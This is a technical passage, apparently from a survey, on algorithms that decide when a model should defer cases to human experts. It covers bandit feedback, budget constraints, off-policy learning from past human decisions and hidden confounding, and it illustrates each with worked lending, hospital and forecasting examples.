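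Wei proves that, for a given estimate, the value never rises as labels accumulate. The estimate below which it is best to stop reviewing therefore moves up towards $c$. In a lending example with a break-even repayment rate of 80%, and discount factors of 0.95 and 0.99, the value after 100 labels was already close to the value with perfect knowledge. UMPIRE's discount on the fee shrinks in a similar way. But Wei's model assumes a constant success rate, so it doesn't account for drift.

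These calculations also assume that each label arrives before the next case. If the expert takes longer, a faulty candidate in VUE stays on the list while its review waits. With $p$ = 3.2%, the candidate makes at most about 31 unreviewed errors on average before the system selects one for review. If the result arrives 100 cases later, it could make up to 100 more. A higher $p$ would reduce the errors before selection but not those during the wait, and the extra reviews could lengthen the wait. CHC would make unnecessary calls to the expert instead. If 50 customers asked the same new question before the expert answered the first of them, CHC could pass on all 50.

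A constant delay adds a fixed number of errors for each faulty candidate, so the rates of growth don't change. But if the system defers cases faster than the experts can review them, the queue and the delay keep growing, and so can the number of errors a faulty candidate makes before the system removes it.

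## What changes if the model's own answers are also scored?

Suppose the team in the running example also finds out whether the model's unreviewed answers were right. On deferred cases it can compare the expert's answer with the model's logged one, so it now knows how the model did on every case. The greedy rule that got stuck under deferral-only feedback then recovers. If it wrongly lets the model decide middle-level cases, the model's errors enter the rule's records and the average soon falls back below 90%. Chernoff's bound, a standard result in probability, shows that the rule makes this mistake on fewer than 100 cases on average, which adds less than 50 to the total loss however long the system runs. Without the scores, the rule could lose nearly 1,500 over 3,000 cases.

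Scoring the model's answers to deferred cases against the expert's requires a log of those answers and an expert who is always right. The bandit formulation assumes neither. The system observes only the result of the action it chose, so it has to learn the expert's accuracy as well as the model's. Under a greedy rule, the system corrects its estimate of an overrated action because it takes that action and observes the results. But it can underrate an action permanently because it stops taking it. If the first few deferrals go badly, it may stop asking the expert, and if the first few autonomous answers go badly, it may defer all such cases from then on.

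### Where the scores come from

Some scores arrive without any effort by the team, such as chargebacks (when a bank reverses a fraudulent payment after the cardholder disputes it), customer complaints about wrong answers, and test results for programs written by a model. Tests come closest to the formal model because they return a result whether the program is right or wrong, at least for the faults they cover. Chargebacks and complaints arrive later, and only when somebody notices a problem.

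*Online Decision Deferral under Budget Constraints* (Reid, Sühr and colleagues, 2024) contrasts content moderation with investment. A platform that removes a post may never learn what would have happened had the post stayed up. An investment firm can use market prices to calculate how the model's portfolio would have done, as long as the firm's own trades did not move the market. The paper calls the investment case full information, although the human's result remains unknown whenever the model decides.

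Sometimes the system sees the results of its own actions but not the expert's. *MixUCB* (Su, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a doctor who takes over the choice of treatment, after which the system may never observe the patient's outcome. In other settings, asking for a score has a drawback. *Confidence-Budget Matching for Sequential Budgeted Learning* points out that requests for feedback make a recommendation service worse for its users. Analyses of deferral as a bandit problem usually assume, for convenience, that asking has no drawback and that the score is immediate and correct.

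### One score for each label and each expert

Dang and colleagues make that assumption in their algorithm for systems with several experts. With $n$ labels and $n_e$ experts, the system has $N=n+n_e$ actions, one for each label and one for each expert. It scores each action with a weighted sum of the case's recorded features and usually takes the available action with the highest score, so it compares experts directly with labels. It leaves out experts who are off duty.

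The system also explores at random. With $m$ available actions and an exploration rate of $\gamma$, it takes action $a$ with probability

$$q(a)=\begin{cases}1-\gamma+\gamma/m & \text{if } a \text{ has the highest score}\\ \gamma/m & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If there are three actions, for example two labels and one expert, and $\gamma$ is 0.1, the preferred action has probability 28/30 and each of the others has probability 1/30.

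The system then applies inverse probability weighting, also called importance weighting, so the result of a non-preferred action counts 30 times. A correct label moves the weights in favour of that label. A deferral moves them in favour of the expert, but by less if the expert was wrong or expensive. When a predicted label is wrong, the weighted result is zero, so the system changes nothing.

These weights make the results correct on average but very noisy. Suppose consulting the expert is a non-preferred action, and the expert would be right on 90% of cases. If a right answer counts as 1, each case contributes 30 with a probability of 3%, and otherwise zero. The mean is the correct 0.9, but the standard deviation is 5.1, compared with 0.3 if the system saw the expert's result every time. The system would therefore need about 290 times as many cases for the same precision. After 1,000 cases,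 the estimate of the expert's accuracy would have a standard error of 16 percentage points. A plain average of the 33 or so observed results would have a standard error of only about 5 points, but it would be biased if the system consulted the expert more often on some kinds of case than on others.

Exploration also does more harm here than under deferral-only feedback, where it uses an expert's time. A bandit system has to give some answers it rates as worse. If it chose at random among 50 labels and one expert, 49 of every 51 choices would be wrong labels.

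Su and colleagues avoid this with MixUCB, which lets an expert decide when the system's estimates are too uncertain. MixUCB picks the action with the best optimistic estimate, then compares that estimate with a pessimistic one for the same action. If they differ by at least a threshold $\Delta$, the expert decides. Otherwise the system acts alone, and as long as its confidence bounds hold, its action falls short of the best one by at most $\Delta$. In a simulation of 300 rounds, the version that never received the results of the expert's actions stopped consulting the expert after about 100 rounds. It still earned less in total than a system that never consulted the expert, because the simulated expert often chose badly.

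### Why regret grows as $T^{2/3}$

The exploration rate $\gamma$ in Dang and colleagues' algorithm balances two sources of regret. Over $T$ cases, random choices add at most about $\gamma T$. The noise in the weighted results grows as $1/\gamma$ and adds regret of order $\sqrt{T/\gamma}$. The two are equal when $\gamma=T^{-1/3}$, and each is then of order $T^{2/3}$. The algorithm follows this pattern by setting $\gamma_t=\min(1/2,\,t^{-1/3})$ on case $t$. The rate is 10% at the 1,000th case and 1% at the millionth, and the first 10,000 cases include about 700 random choices.

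The full bound on expected regret is

$$O\big((BN^{3/2}\rho+1)\,T^{2/3}\big)$$

where $B$ limits the size of the weights and $\rho$ the size of the features. It describes how fast regret grows and is not a useful estimate for a small system. With 10 actions and 10,000 cases, it exceeds 15,000 even if $B$, $\rho$ and the hidden constant are all 1, although no case can cost more than 1.

Dang and colleagues prove a rate of $\sqrt T$ under an extra condition. Each label has a value equal to its probability, and each expert has a value of 1 minus the expected cost of asking, including errors. On every case, the largest value must make up at least $1-1/\sqrt T$ of the total, which is 99% for 10,000 cases. Because the labels' values add up to 1, an expert can never hold more than half of the total. The condition therefore requires one label to be almost certain and every available expert to have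 a value near 0, which leaves the system almost no reason to defer. If a label is certain and an expert who is always right costs 0.09, the label's share is only 52%. Dang and colleagues describe the condition as a theoretical low-noise case and do not claim that their experiments satisfy it.

Both results compare the system with the best fixed rule of the same linear form, and they assume that this one rule minimises the training loss on every case. The cases may follow any pattern and the experts' accuracy may drift, but both must be set before the system makes its random choices. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a fraudster who adapts to the system's decisions, although the guarantee for VUE, the uniform explorer of Gangrade and colleagues, does.

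In the main experiment, the system classified 100,000 Reuters news articles into four categories with the help of three simulated experts. Each expert knew two categories and guessed at random on the others. In the hardest version, experts came and went while their knowledge changed. For example, the expert who began by knowing categories 1 and 2 ended by knowing 3 and 4. The experts the system consulted were still highly accurate, and its own accuracy rose during the drift. With real human labels for small images (CIFAR10H), the system had a lower loss than a rule that deferred by confidence. The theorem's guarantee does not cover the Reuters tests, because they updated the weights differently and used about 6,100 random choices, nearly twice as many as the theorem's schedule.

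### Deferral with a budget

Reid and colleagues leave the model as it is and learn only when to defer. Their system can either let the model decide for free or pay for a human decision out of a fixed total budget. It estimates the model's reward, the human's reward and the cost of asking, each with a generalised linear model, which passes a weighted sum of the features through a fixed curve.

After a short random phase, the system explores by optimism. It uses the highest rewards and the lowest cost that are still plausible given its data, and defers when

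$$\tilde r_h(x)-\lambda_t\,\tilde c(x)>\tilde r_m(x)$$

where $\tilde r_h$ and $\tilde r_m$ are the optimistic rewards of the human and the model, $\tilde c$ is the optimistic cost, and $\lambda_t$ is a price on the budget. The price rises when the system spends faster than the budget allows and falls when it spends more slowly. Since the system gives an expert it knows little about the benefit of the doubt, a few bad results do not end the deferrals.

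Optimism works here, unlike in the setting of Jarrett and colleagues, because the system sees the result of whatever it tries.

Regret grows roughly as $\sqrt T$ if the budget is larger than $\sqrt d\,T^{3/4}$, where $T$ is the number of cases and $d$ is the number of features. For 50,000 cases and 20 features, this threshold is about 15,000 if constants are ignored. In a simulation with these numbers and a budget of 8,000, average regret per case still fell over time, so a smaller budget may be enough.

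The main experiments use full information, so they don't test bandit feedback. In a simulation where the human was better than the model on average and their strengths were unrelated, the method clearly beat a threshold rule that used the model's exact expected reward but no information about the human. When the human was strong exactly where the model was weak, the two methods did about equally well, because knowing where the model was weak was enough to decide when to defer.

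*Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) criticises the reliance on a generalised linear model and argues that general bandit algorithms are not designed to minimise the deferral loss. The paper's goal is a rule that works well on new cases and needs few expert labels for training, and it is unclear how one reward could express both aims. The objection about deferral loss matters less to a team that only wants good decisions while the system runs.

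### A human with private information

A doctor may know things the model does not, such as which diseases run in a patient's family. *A Bandit Model for Human-Machine Decision Making with Private Information and Opacity* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2022) studies how much such private information slows learning. In the paper's setup, the machine looks at its own data and sends the human a message, which could be a risk score, an alert or a highlighted image. The human combines the message with private information and takes one of $K$ actions, and both then see the reward. The machine has $N_1$ policies for choosing messages, and the human has $N_2$ policies for acting on them.

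If both saw the same information and knew each other's policies, they could keep regret below

$$\sqrt{2TK\ln(N_1N_2)}$$

The logarithm lets them consider very many policies, because from one result they learn about all the policies that would have led to the same action. With private information, regret can be at least of order $\sqrt{TN_1}$, even if there are only two actions and the human never changes. The result doesn't show how the human would have responded to a different message, so in the worst case the machine has to try its policies one by one. The same bound holds without private information if the machine lacks information about how the human interprets its messages, which Bordt and von Luxburg call opacity.

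Deferral to a fixed human is much easier. The machine has only $K+1$ possible messages, namely the $K$ answers and "defer". When it defers a case, the result counts as evidence about every policy that would have deferred that case. Bordt and von Luxburg show that regret is then at most

$$\sqrt{8T(K+1)\ln N_1}$$

With two possible answers and 10,000 cases, this bound is about 1,290 for 1,000 policies and about 1,820 for a million. The same increase in policies multiplies the $\sqrt{TN_1}$ bound by about 32.

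When the human learns too, fast learning is still possible if the ranking of the machine's policies doesn't depend on the human's policy, and vice versa. This holds when a fixed rule assigns each case to the human or the machine, because neither then affects the other's cases. It may not hold when the deferral rule is still being learned. Suppose a doctor is still working out how to read an unusual kind of scan. Whether the system should defer such scans depends on which method the doctor settles on, but the doctor can compare methods only on the scans the system defers.

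Bordt and von Luxburg conjecture that learning is slow even when the machine only suggests one of two actions and the human learns when to override it. They prove that it helps if the human can tell the machine which policy to use. Regret then grows only logarithmically with the number of human policies, but still with the square root of the number of machine policies. Some hospitals do something similar when they train a few candidate models on old records and test which one works best with their doctors. Bordt and von Luxburg add that in medicine such exploration is often possible only in controlled studies before deployment.

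### Correcting the expert's answer

An expert with a predictable bias can be useful even if its raw answers are poor. Suppose a system's own temperature forecast has an average squared error of 3. An outside forecast would have an error of 1, but it always runs 2 degrees too high, which raises its error to 5. A router that can only accept or ignore the outside forecast should always ignore it. If the system can subtract the 2 degrees, the error falls to 1. Adding a fee of 0.5 for the forecast brings the total to 1.5, half the error of the system's own forecast.

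The method of Montreuil and colleagues learns such corrections while it decides which forecasts to buy. Before buying an answer, it sets the correction as a function of how far that answer will differ from its own forecast. The difficulty comes early, when the correction is still poor. In the example, the first purchases cost about 5.5 each, so a greedy router stops buying and the correction gets no more data.

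To prevent this, the method calculates a limit on the total error that unfinished corrections can cause. It gives less weight to results from purchases it was very uncertain about, and it favours experts whose corrected error might still be low. With high probability, its regret grows no faster than $\sqrt T\log(T+1)$. The proof assumes that a fixed formula gives the best correction for each expert and that the expected errors are linear in known features. It also assumes that the system sees the actual outcome after every case, which is more than bandit feedback provides.

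On four data streams, the method's total cost was 1.7% to 7.3% lower than that of the best of seven methods that used answers unchanged. With the same corrections, the best alternative router did equally well on three of the four streams, so most of the advantage there seems to come from the corrections rather than better routing. The experts were simulated sensors and trained models, so the tests do not show whether people's errors are regular enough to correct in this way.

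### Comparison with deferral-only feedback

The guarantees for scored answers do not grow more slowly than those for deferral-only feedback. The table leaves out logarithmic factors and constants.

| Method | What the system sees | Comparison rule | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL-PBD | The label after a deferral | The best rule that knows each level's accuracy | $\log T$ if accuracies are clearly above or below the threshold, otherwise $\sqrt T$ |
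| VUE, Gangrade and colleagues | The label after a deferral | The best error-free candidate | $\sqrt T$ mistakes and $\sqrt T$ excess deferrals |
| Dang and colleagues | The result of the chosen action | The best fixed linear rule | $T^{2/3}$ |
| Reid and colleagues | The result of the chosen action, sometimes also the model's | The best fixed policy within the budget on average | $\sqrt T$ with a large enough budget |
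| Bordt and von Luxburg, fixed human | The result of the chosen action | The best of $N_1$ policies | $\sqrt T$ |
| Montreuil and colleagues | The outcome of every case, and an expert's answer if bought | The best choice of expert and correction on each case | $\sqrt T$ |

The rates are for problems of different difficulty. KL-PBD learns one accuracy for each confidence level and assumes the expert is always right. Dang and colleagues' system learns a whole classifier and several changing experts from only right-or-wrong signals. Scored answers let these methods drop the assumption that the expert is always right, but only if the scores are correct.

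### When silence counts as success

Suppose only 30% of wrong answers lead to a complaint, and the team records every other answer as correct. At the middle level, the model makes 450 errors in 3,000 cases, but the team logs only 135, which gives an error rate of 4.5% instead of 15%. That is below the 10% threshold, so the team lets the model decide and misses out on the 1,500 that reviews would have saved.

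More data or exploration does not correct this, because the estimated accuracy settles at 95.5%. The team would have been better off without these scores, because KL-PBD would then not have used the silent cases and would have continued its reviews. If only 20% of errors led to complaints, even the low level's 40% error rate would look like 8%.

Importance weights do not help either, because they correct for the system's choice of action, which has a known probability, whereas here the customer chooses whether to complain. Dropping the cases without complaints would leave only wrong answers.

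If the team knew that 30% of errors led to complaints, it could divide 4.5% by 0.3 and recover the true rate of 15%. But people are probably less likely to notice a wrong answer that sounds plausible. If 30% is the average for all errors but 10% of errors at the middle level lead to complaints, the logged error rate there would be 1.5%, and dividing by 0.3 would give 5% instead of the true 15%.

Delay adds to the problem because chargebacks can take weeks. If the team counts recent payments as correct until someone disputes them, the newest decisions look best. A model update that doubled the error rate could seem like an improvement for its first few weeks. To find out how many errors go unreported at each level, the team has to check some of the answers that nobody complained about.

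## Can a deferral rule be learned from past human decisions?

The methods so far learn while the system runs, so they gather data through extra reviews or by making mistakes. An organisation that has not yet deployed a model often already has years of records in which people decided every case. A hospital's files, for example, contain each patient's recorded features, the drug a doctor chose, and whether the patient recovered. The hospital may want to learn from these files which future patients a model should handle and which it should leave to the doctors.

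These records are missing different information from the logs of a running deferral system. Doctors decided every case, so the hospital can estimate their success rate for any kind of patient by averaging the outcomes. The records don't show what would have happened if the doctors had chosen another drug, which matters because a model is useful only where its choices differ from theirs.

Statisticians describe this gap with potential outcomes. Each patient has one potential outcome for every available action, which is the result that would follow from that action. With two drugs, a patient has two potential outcomes, but the file contains only the one for the drug the patient took. The other is a counterfactual, and no later measurement can recover it.

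### Reweighting the record

A policy is a rule that gives each action a probability, depending on the recorded features $x$. Let $\pi_0(a\mid x)$ be the doctors' past policy, or the propensity of action $a$, and let $\pi(a\mid x)$ be a new policy that the hospital wants to evaluate. If $\bar r(x,a)$ is the average potential outcome of action $a$ for patients with features $x$, the value of the new policy is

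$$V(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_a \pi(a\mid x)\,\bar r(x,a)\Big]=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_a \pi_0(a\mid x)\,\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_0(a\mid x)}\,\bar r(x,a)\Big]=\mathbb{E}_{\text{log}}\Big[\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_0(a\mid x)}\,r\Big]$$

The middle step multiplies and divides by the same number, which requires positivity. The last step treats the sum as an average over what the doctors did and replaces the potential outcome with the recorded result $r$. This requires ignorability, meaning that among patients with the same file, those who received a drug have the same average potential outcome as those who didn't. It also requires consistency, meaning that the recorded result is the potential outcome of the recorded action.

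The hospital can therefore estimate the value from $N$ past cases as

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_0(a_i\mid x_i)}\,r_i$$

This is inverse probability weighting applied to actions instead of to selection for review. Suppose the hospital has records of 200 patients, half younger and half older, and age is the only recorded feature.

| Age | Drug given | Patients | Recovered | Propensity | Weight | Weighted recoveries |
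|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | A | 80 | 40 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 50 |
| Younger | B | 20 | 16 | 0.2 | 5 | 80 |
| Older | A | 90 | 72 | 0.9 | 1.11 | 80 |
| Older | B | 10 | 4 | 0.1 | 10 | 40 |

The last column estimates how many of the 100 patients of that age would have recovered if all of them had received that drug. Giving everyone drug A would lead to 50 + 80 = 130 recoveries, or 65%, and giving everyone drug B would lead to 120, or 60%. But the observed recovery rate was higher for B, with 20 of 30 patients recovering (67%), than for A, with 112 of 170 (66%). This is because two-thirds of the patients who took B were younger, and B works better for younger patients.

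The weights remove this bias but add noise. If one more of the ten older patients on drug B had recovered, the estimate for B would have risen to 65% and the two policies would have tied. Researchers often cap the weights, which reduces the noise but brings back some bias.

### Adding the doctors' own results

Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues (2021), in *Human-AI Collaboration with Bandit Feedback*, use this estimate to train a model together with a deferral rule. If $d(x)$ is the probability of deferring a case to a human and $C(x)$ is the cost of the human's time, they maximise

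$$\sum_{i=1}^N\Big[d(x_i)\,\big(r_i-C(x_i)\big)+\big(1-d(x_i)\big)\,\frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{\hat\pi_0(a_i\mid x_i)}\,r_i\Big]$$

The first term is the human's reward on deferred cases. It needs no weights because the log records what happens when people make these decisions. The second term is the model's estimated reward on the cases it keeps. The propensities $\hat\pi_0$ are estimates, since people rarely know the probabilities behind their own choices. In their experiments, Gao and colleagues estimated them with a random forest and capped the weights at 10.

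The objective assumes that people will decide deferred cases as they decided similar cases in the past. Gao and colleagues consider this likely because the humans in their system never see the model's output. The assumption could still fail if, for example, doctors who receive only the difficult patients become tired or more skilled.

There are two ways to maximise the objective. Two-stage training first fits the model to all past cases, as if it would decide every case, then holds the model fixed and learns the deferral rule. Joint training learns the model and the deferral rule together.

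The hospital's records show why the difference matters. Suppose the model is so simple that it has to recommend the same drug to every patient it handles, and there is no penalty for deferring to a doctor. In two-stage training, the model chooses drug A, which gives 130 recoveries overall, compared with 120 for the other drug. The deferral rule then compares the model with the doctors in each age group. Among older patients, A gives 80 recoveries and the doctors had 76, so the model handles them. Among younger patients, A gives 50 and the doctors had 56, so they go to the doctors. The total is 136 recoveries, slightly more than the 132 the doctors achieved alone.

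Joint training produces a better combination. The model recommends drug B and keeps only the younger patients, 80 of whom recover. The doctors take the older patients, for whom they nearly always chose the right drug, and 76 recover, for a total of 156. The team does better than before, even though the model is worse when judged on all patients.

### What the experiments found

Testing such a method requires outcomes for actions that nobody took. Gao and colleagues got them from datasets in which each item has one or more correct labels. Choosing a label counts as an action, with a reward of 1 if the label is correct and 0 otherwise. The training log contains only the reward for the label the human chose, but the researchers know all the correct labels, so they can score any policy.

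The experiments used photographs of scenes (Scene) and a collection of texts (TMC) with three simulated experts. These were either models trained on part of the data with full labels, or experts that chose a correct label with a fixed probability of 60%, 70% or 80%. Two other datasets had answers from real crowd workers: images labelled by 18 people (MLC) and passages from biomedical journals labelled by five (Focus). The table gives the total reward on the test cases after subtracting a penalty for each human decision, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

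| Data and fee per human decision | Humans alone | Model alone | Two-stage | Joint | Joint, choosing the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene, trained experts, 0.3 | 341 | 376 | 379 | 423 | 425 |
| Scene, fixed-accuracy experts, 0.3 | 295 | 358 | 365 | 392 | 408 |
| TMC, trained experts, 0.3 | 4,920 | 5,544 | 5,643 | 5,736 | 5,788 |
| TMC, fixed-accuracy experts, 0.3 | 3,435 | 4,438 | 4,362 | 4,514 | 4,935 |
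| MLC, crowd workers, 0.3 | 53.8 | 66.5 | 77.1 | 79.2 | not tested |
| Focus, crowd workers, 0 | 250.3 | 231.2 | 231.5 | 250.3 | 270.4 |
| Focus, crowd workers, 0.1 | 220.3 | 231.2 | 231.0 | 239.7 | 245.2 |
| Focus, crowd workers, 0.3 | 160.3 | 231.2 | 231.2 | 230.3 | 229.8 |

Joint training did better than two-stage training in every row except the last, where human decisions were so expensive that it was best to leave nearly everything to the model. Two-stage training was sometimes no better than the model alone. On Focus with free human decisions, the jointly trained system only matched the humans.

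In the last column, the system also chooses which person receives a deferred case. The log records only the result of whoever decided the case, so each person's results need a weight as well. If a case was equally likely to go to any of three experts, the result of the one who decided it counts three times. The printed objective also divides the model's reward by this assignment probability, which would count it once for every expert on the team. The model's reward should be divided only by the probability of the action.

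On Focus, the system that chose its experts sent no cases to the fifth worker, who was right only 64% of the time. This explains much of its advantage over asking a random worker. The best worker was right 93% of the time, so sending all 300 test cases to that person would have given about 279 correct answers. If human decisions were free, that would have beaten the learned system's 270. A real team could seldom do this, because one person can't handle all the work, but the experiment had no such limit.

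### Why stronger models gain less

Gao and colleagues also varied the size of the model on MLC. With two hidden units, the model alone scored 66.5 and the jointly trained team 79.2, a gain of 12.7. With eight, the scores rose to 77.7 and 86.4, but the team's gain over the model fell to 8.7. The researchers had expected this, since a perfect model would leave nothing for people to add.

Ignorability gives a more general reason. If it holds, the humans' average reward on cases with features $x$ is

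$$\sum_a \pi_0(a\mid x)\,\bar r(x,a)\;\le\;\max_a \bar r(x,a)$$

because an average can't exceed its largest member. Given enough data, a model flexible enough to find the best action for every $x$ would do at least as well as the humans on every kind of case, without their fee. In the hospital example, a model that could take age into account would give drug B to younger patients and drug A to older ones. That leads to 160 recoveries, more than any combination with the doctors.

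Under this assumption, people are useful only because the model is too simple or the records too few. But the usual reason for deferring to a doctor is that the doctor may know something the model doesn't. Gao and colleagues don't give their experts such extra information because it would violate ignorability. The fixed-accuracy experts nearly have it anyway, because they choose the correct label with the same probability even where the recorded features don't reveal it. Their choices can therefore carry information that the estimated propensities miss.

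### Actions that no human ever took

Positivity can fail as well. *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an airline that never offers large compensation to passengers with minor delays. The log then contains no results for that action with those passengers, and the weighted estimate in effect gives it a reward of zero. If the hospital's doctors had always given older patients drug A, the estimate for giving everyone drug B would be 80 recoveries in 200, or 40%, when the true value is 60%.

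Like the work of De-Arteaga and colleagues, the paper assumes that experts who always make the same choice are right. For decisions with two actions and two possible rewards, it fills in the lower reward for the action that nobody chose. This changes little if failure has a reward of zero, because the weighted estimate already assigns zero to actions that nobody chose, but it matters if failure has another value, such as a loss of 1.

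Gao and colleagues prove that the resulting error is no larger than the average loss caused by the experts' own mistakes on these cases. The proof works if exactly one of the two actions would succeed. If both drugs would cure an older patient, the doctor who chose A made no mistake, but the assumption that B would have failed is still wrong. You can't tell from the log whether this has happened, because it has no results for B. The researchers advise users of the method to examine the assumption carefully.

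The paper also adds a filter, trained on the past cases, that sends a new case to a human if it looks unlike anything in the log, whatever the deferral rule recommends. This is sensible if people adapt to unfamiliar cases better than models do, but the old records contain no evidence about how the hospital's own doctors would do on such cases. Once the system is running, the team can use a small set of new results to adjust how unusual a case must be before the filter defers it.

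Another approach is for actions with some data, but not enough. *Policy Learning with Abstention* first finds all the policies that look nearly optimal in the log, then abstains on cases where they disagree. In the hospital example, the policies "A for everyone" and "B for everyone" differ by only a few recoveries, so a system might defer instead of relying on the ranking. When the propensities are known, the paper proves that regret shrinks in proportion to one over the number of logged cases. It assigns abstention a value slightly above that of a random guess, so it does not measure how well a particular human performs.

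### When doctors treat the sicker patients

A larger log reduces the noise in the weights but doesn't correct a failure of ignorability. Suppose 1,000 patients have identical files, and doctors decide whether to give each one a risky treatment. Half are severely ill, which the doctors can see at the bedside but nobody records.

| | Severely ill (500) | Mildly ill (500) |
|---|---|---|
| Would recover if treated | 50% | 70% |
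| Would recover if untreated | 20% | 90% |
| Share the doctors treat | 80% | 20% |

The doctors treat 500 patients, of whom 270 (54%) recover. Of the 500 they leave untreated, 380 (76%) recover. In the log, the propensity of treatment is one half for everyone, so each patient has a weight of 2. The weighted estimates of the recovery rate are therefore 54% for treating everyone and 76% for treating no one.

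The true values are 60% and 55%, so the estimates rank the two policies in the wrong order. The doctors, who recognise severe illness most of the time, achieve 65%, better than either policy. But a system trained with the objective of Gao and colleagues would compare the doctors' 65% with the mistaken estimate of 76% and take all these patients away from the doctors, and recoveries would fall from 650 to 550 per thousand.

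The doctors' private knowledge makes them the right people to decide, but it also makes the model look better than it is. This problem can't be detected from the log, because the same numbers would appear if all 1,000 patients were equally ill, the doctors had decided by coin toss, and the treatment was harmful.

### Putting a limit on the hidden information

Several researchers replace ignorability with a limit on how much the unrecorded information could have influenced the doctors. They use the marginal sensitivity model, which compares two versions of the propensity. One, $e(x)$, is the chance of treatment given only the file. The other, $e(x,u)$, also takes account of an unrecorded factor $u$. For some number $\Lambda$ of at least 1, the model assumes

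$$\frac1\Lambda\;\le\;\frac{e(x,u)}{1-e(x,u)}\Big/\frac{e(x)}{1-e(x)}\;\le\;\Lambda$$

If $\Lambda$ is 1, the unrecorded factor has no influence and ignorability holds. In the example, the odds of treatment are 1 to 1 based on the file alone, but 4 to 1 for severely ill patients and 1 to 4 for mildly ill ones, so the correct value of $\Lambda$ is 4.

This assumption limits the possible effect of treatment but can't determine it. To find out what treating everyone would achieve, the hospital needs the recovery rate that the 500 untreated patients would have had with treatment. If $\Lambda$ is 4, each potential result is between a quarter and four times as common among the untreated patients as among the treated ones. Of the treated patients, 54% recovered and 46% did not. So with treatment, at least 13.5% of the untreated patients would have recovered and at least 11.5% would not, which puts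 their recovery rate between 13.5% and 88.5%.

Averaging this with the 54% for the other half gives a range of 34% to 71% for treating everyone. The same calculation gives 48% to 85% for treating no one. Withholding treatment could therefore be anywhere from 51 points better than giving it to 24 points worse.

*Quantifying Ignorance in Individual-Level Causal-Effect Estimates under Hidden Confounding* (2021) turns such a range into a deferral rule. The system recommends an action only if the range of possible effects excludes zero, and otherwise it defers. In the example, it would correctly defer. The paper tested the rule on data from a programme for infants (IHDP), with simulated outcomes and one recorded feature hidden from the model. The error rate of the remaining recommendations fell as the system deferred more cases. The results were best when the range allowed for scarce data and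 poor overlap as well as hidden information. *B-Learner* (2023) calculates its ranges differently but uses the same deferral rule and the same test.

The answer depends on $\Lambda$, which can't be estimated from the log. If the hospital assumed a value of 1.5, the estimated range would favour withholding treatment by at least 8 points, and the system would make the wrong choice for all 1,000 patients instead of deferring. It would defer only if the assumed value were about 1.9 or higher. Every log of this kind is compatible with a value of 1, so no amount of such data can show that 1.5 is too low. To get a sense of scale, the hospital could hide a recorded feature, such as age, and see how far the odds of treatment move, but the unrecorded information might matter more than any recorded feature. A randomised trial would provide better evidence.

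### How good is the expert?

A system that defers whenever the best action is uncertain does not account for how well the expert chooses. Ghoummaid and Shalit (2024), in *When to Act and When to Ask*, address this by extending Mozannar and Sontag's approach, which treats deferral as one more class. Their system learns to pick the choice with the lowest loss. They calculate the losses for acting from bounds under the marginal sensitivity model, and the loss for deferring from the outcome that followed the expert's decision.

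Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Target for Learning to Defer Under Hidden Confounding*, object that a single outcome is too noisy for this purpose. In their example, a patient's average outcome could be between 5 and 15 without treatment and between 8 and 18 with it. The expert chose treatment. If the outcome was 17, the loss from deferring is 5 − 17 = −12, but if it was 9, the loss is 5 − 9 = −4. So two patients with the same file can give the learner very different signals about the value of deferral.

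This adds noise rather than bias. The noise averages out over many similar patients, leaving a measure of how well the expert did on them. The noise matters most when the log is small or outcomes vary greatly.

Li and colleagues propose a training target that does not use the individual outcome. The deferral score is the length of the overlap between the two ranges divided by the length they cover together, which is 7/13, or 0.54, in their example. The scores for the two actions depend on the midpoints of the ranges, 10 and 13, and come to 0.39 and 0.61. The system chooses the option with the highest of the three scores, so here it would recommend treatment, even though the ranges overlap by more than half.

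The target is steadier, but it doesn't account for how well the expert did. In the hospital example with $\Lambda$ set correctly to 4, the ranges overlap by 24 points and together cover 51, which gives a deferral score of 0.46. Withholding treatment scores higher, at 0.63, so a system that learned this target exactly would treat no one. Under that policy 55% of patients would recover, compared with 65% under the doctors in the log. The paper's main guarantee does not rule this out, because it compares the learned policy with the policy the target defines.

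In the paper's simulations, the method did better than nearly all the other learned policies. Averaged over 200 simulated versions of the infant data, it also deferred less than a third as often as Ghoummaid and Shalit's method. On synthetic data, where the true $\Lambda$ was about 12, its results stayed stable when the assumed value was much lower or higher, while those of two competing methods got clearly worse. All the experts were simulated, so it remains unclear how often real hospitals resemble the example in which the target fails.

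Gao and Yin developed ConfHAI, one of the competing methods, to deal with hidden information. It allows each logged case a range of weights, set by the chosen $\Lambda$, and selects the policy that does best under the least favourable weights. For the patients in the hospital example, the weight could be anything from 1.25 to 5 instead of exactly 2. With these ranges, the worst-case recovery rate is 34% for treating everyone and 48% for treating no one. The doctors' actual rate of 65% needs no weights, so it has no such worst case. On this comparison, the system would defer unless a doctor's time were valued at more than about 17 percentage points of recovery. Li and colleagues criticise this approach because a few rare cases can receive very large weights and make the result unstable.

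These methods also assume that deferred cases go to the same expert who made the logged decisions, with access to the same unrecorded information. A hospital might break this assumption by sending deferred cases to a specialist who reads the file remotely and never sees the patient. The old records can't show whether the assumption will hold after deployment.

### Shadow variables

Another approach tries to recover the missing outcomes exactly rather than bound them. Chu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Causal Decision Making with One-sided Feedback*, study decisions such as bank loans, where rejected applications have no outcome. They allow the lender's decision to depend on private information about who will repay. In place of ignorability, they require a shadow variable, a recorded feature that helps predict repayment but is independent of the lender's decision given the other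 recorded features and whether the applicant would repay. By contrast, an instrumental variable, such as the random assignment of judges, affects the decision directly.

Suppose a lender approves applicants based partly on an unrecorded interview. The lender does not look at an applicant's number of social connections, although it predicts repayment.

| Social connections | Applicants | Approved and repaid | Approved and defaulted |
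|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 1,000 | 400 | 200 |
| Some | 1,000 | 520 | 140 |
| Many | 1,000 | 640 | 80 |

Let each approved applicant who repaid stand for $a$ applicants of that kind, and each one who defaulted stand for $b$. If connections played no part in the decision, $a$ and $b$ are the same in every row, and each row has to add up to 1,000 applicants:

$$400a+200b=1000,\qquad 520a+140b=1000,\qquad 640a+80b=1000$$

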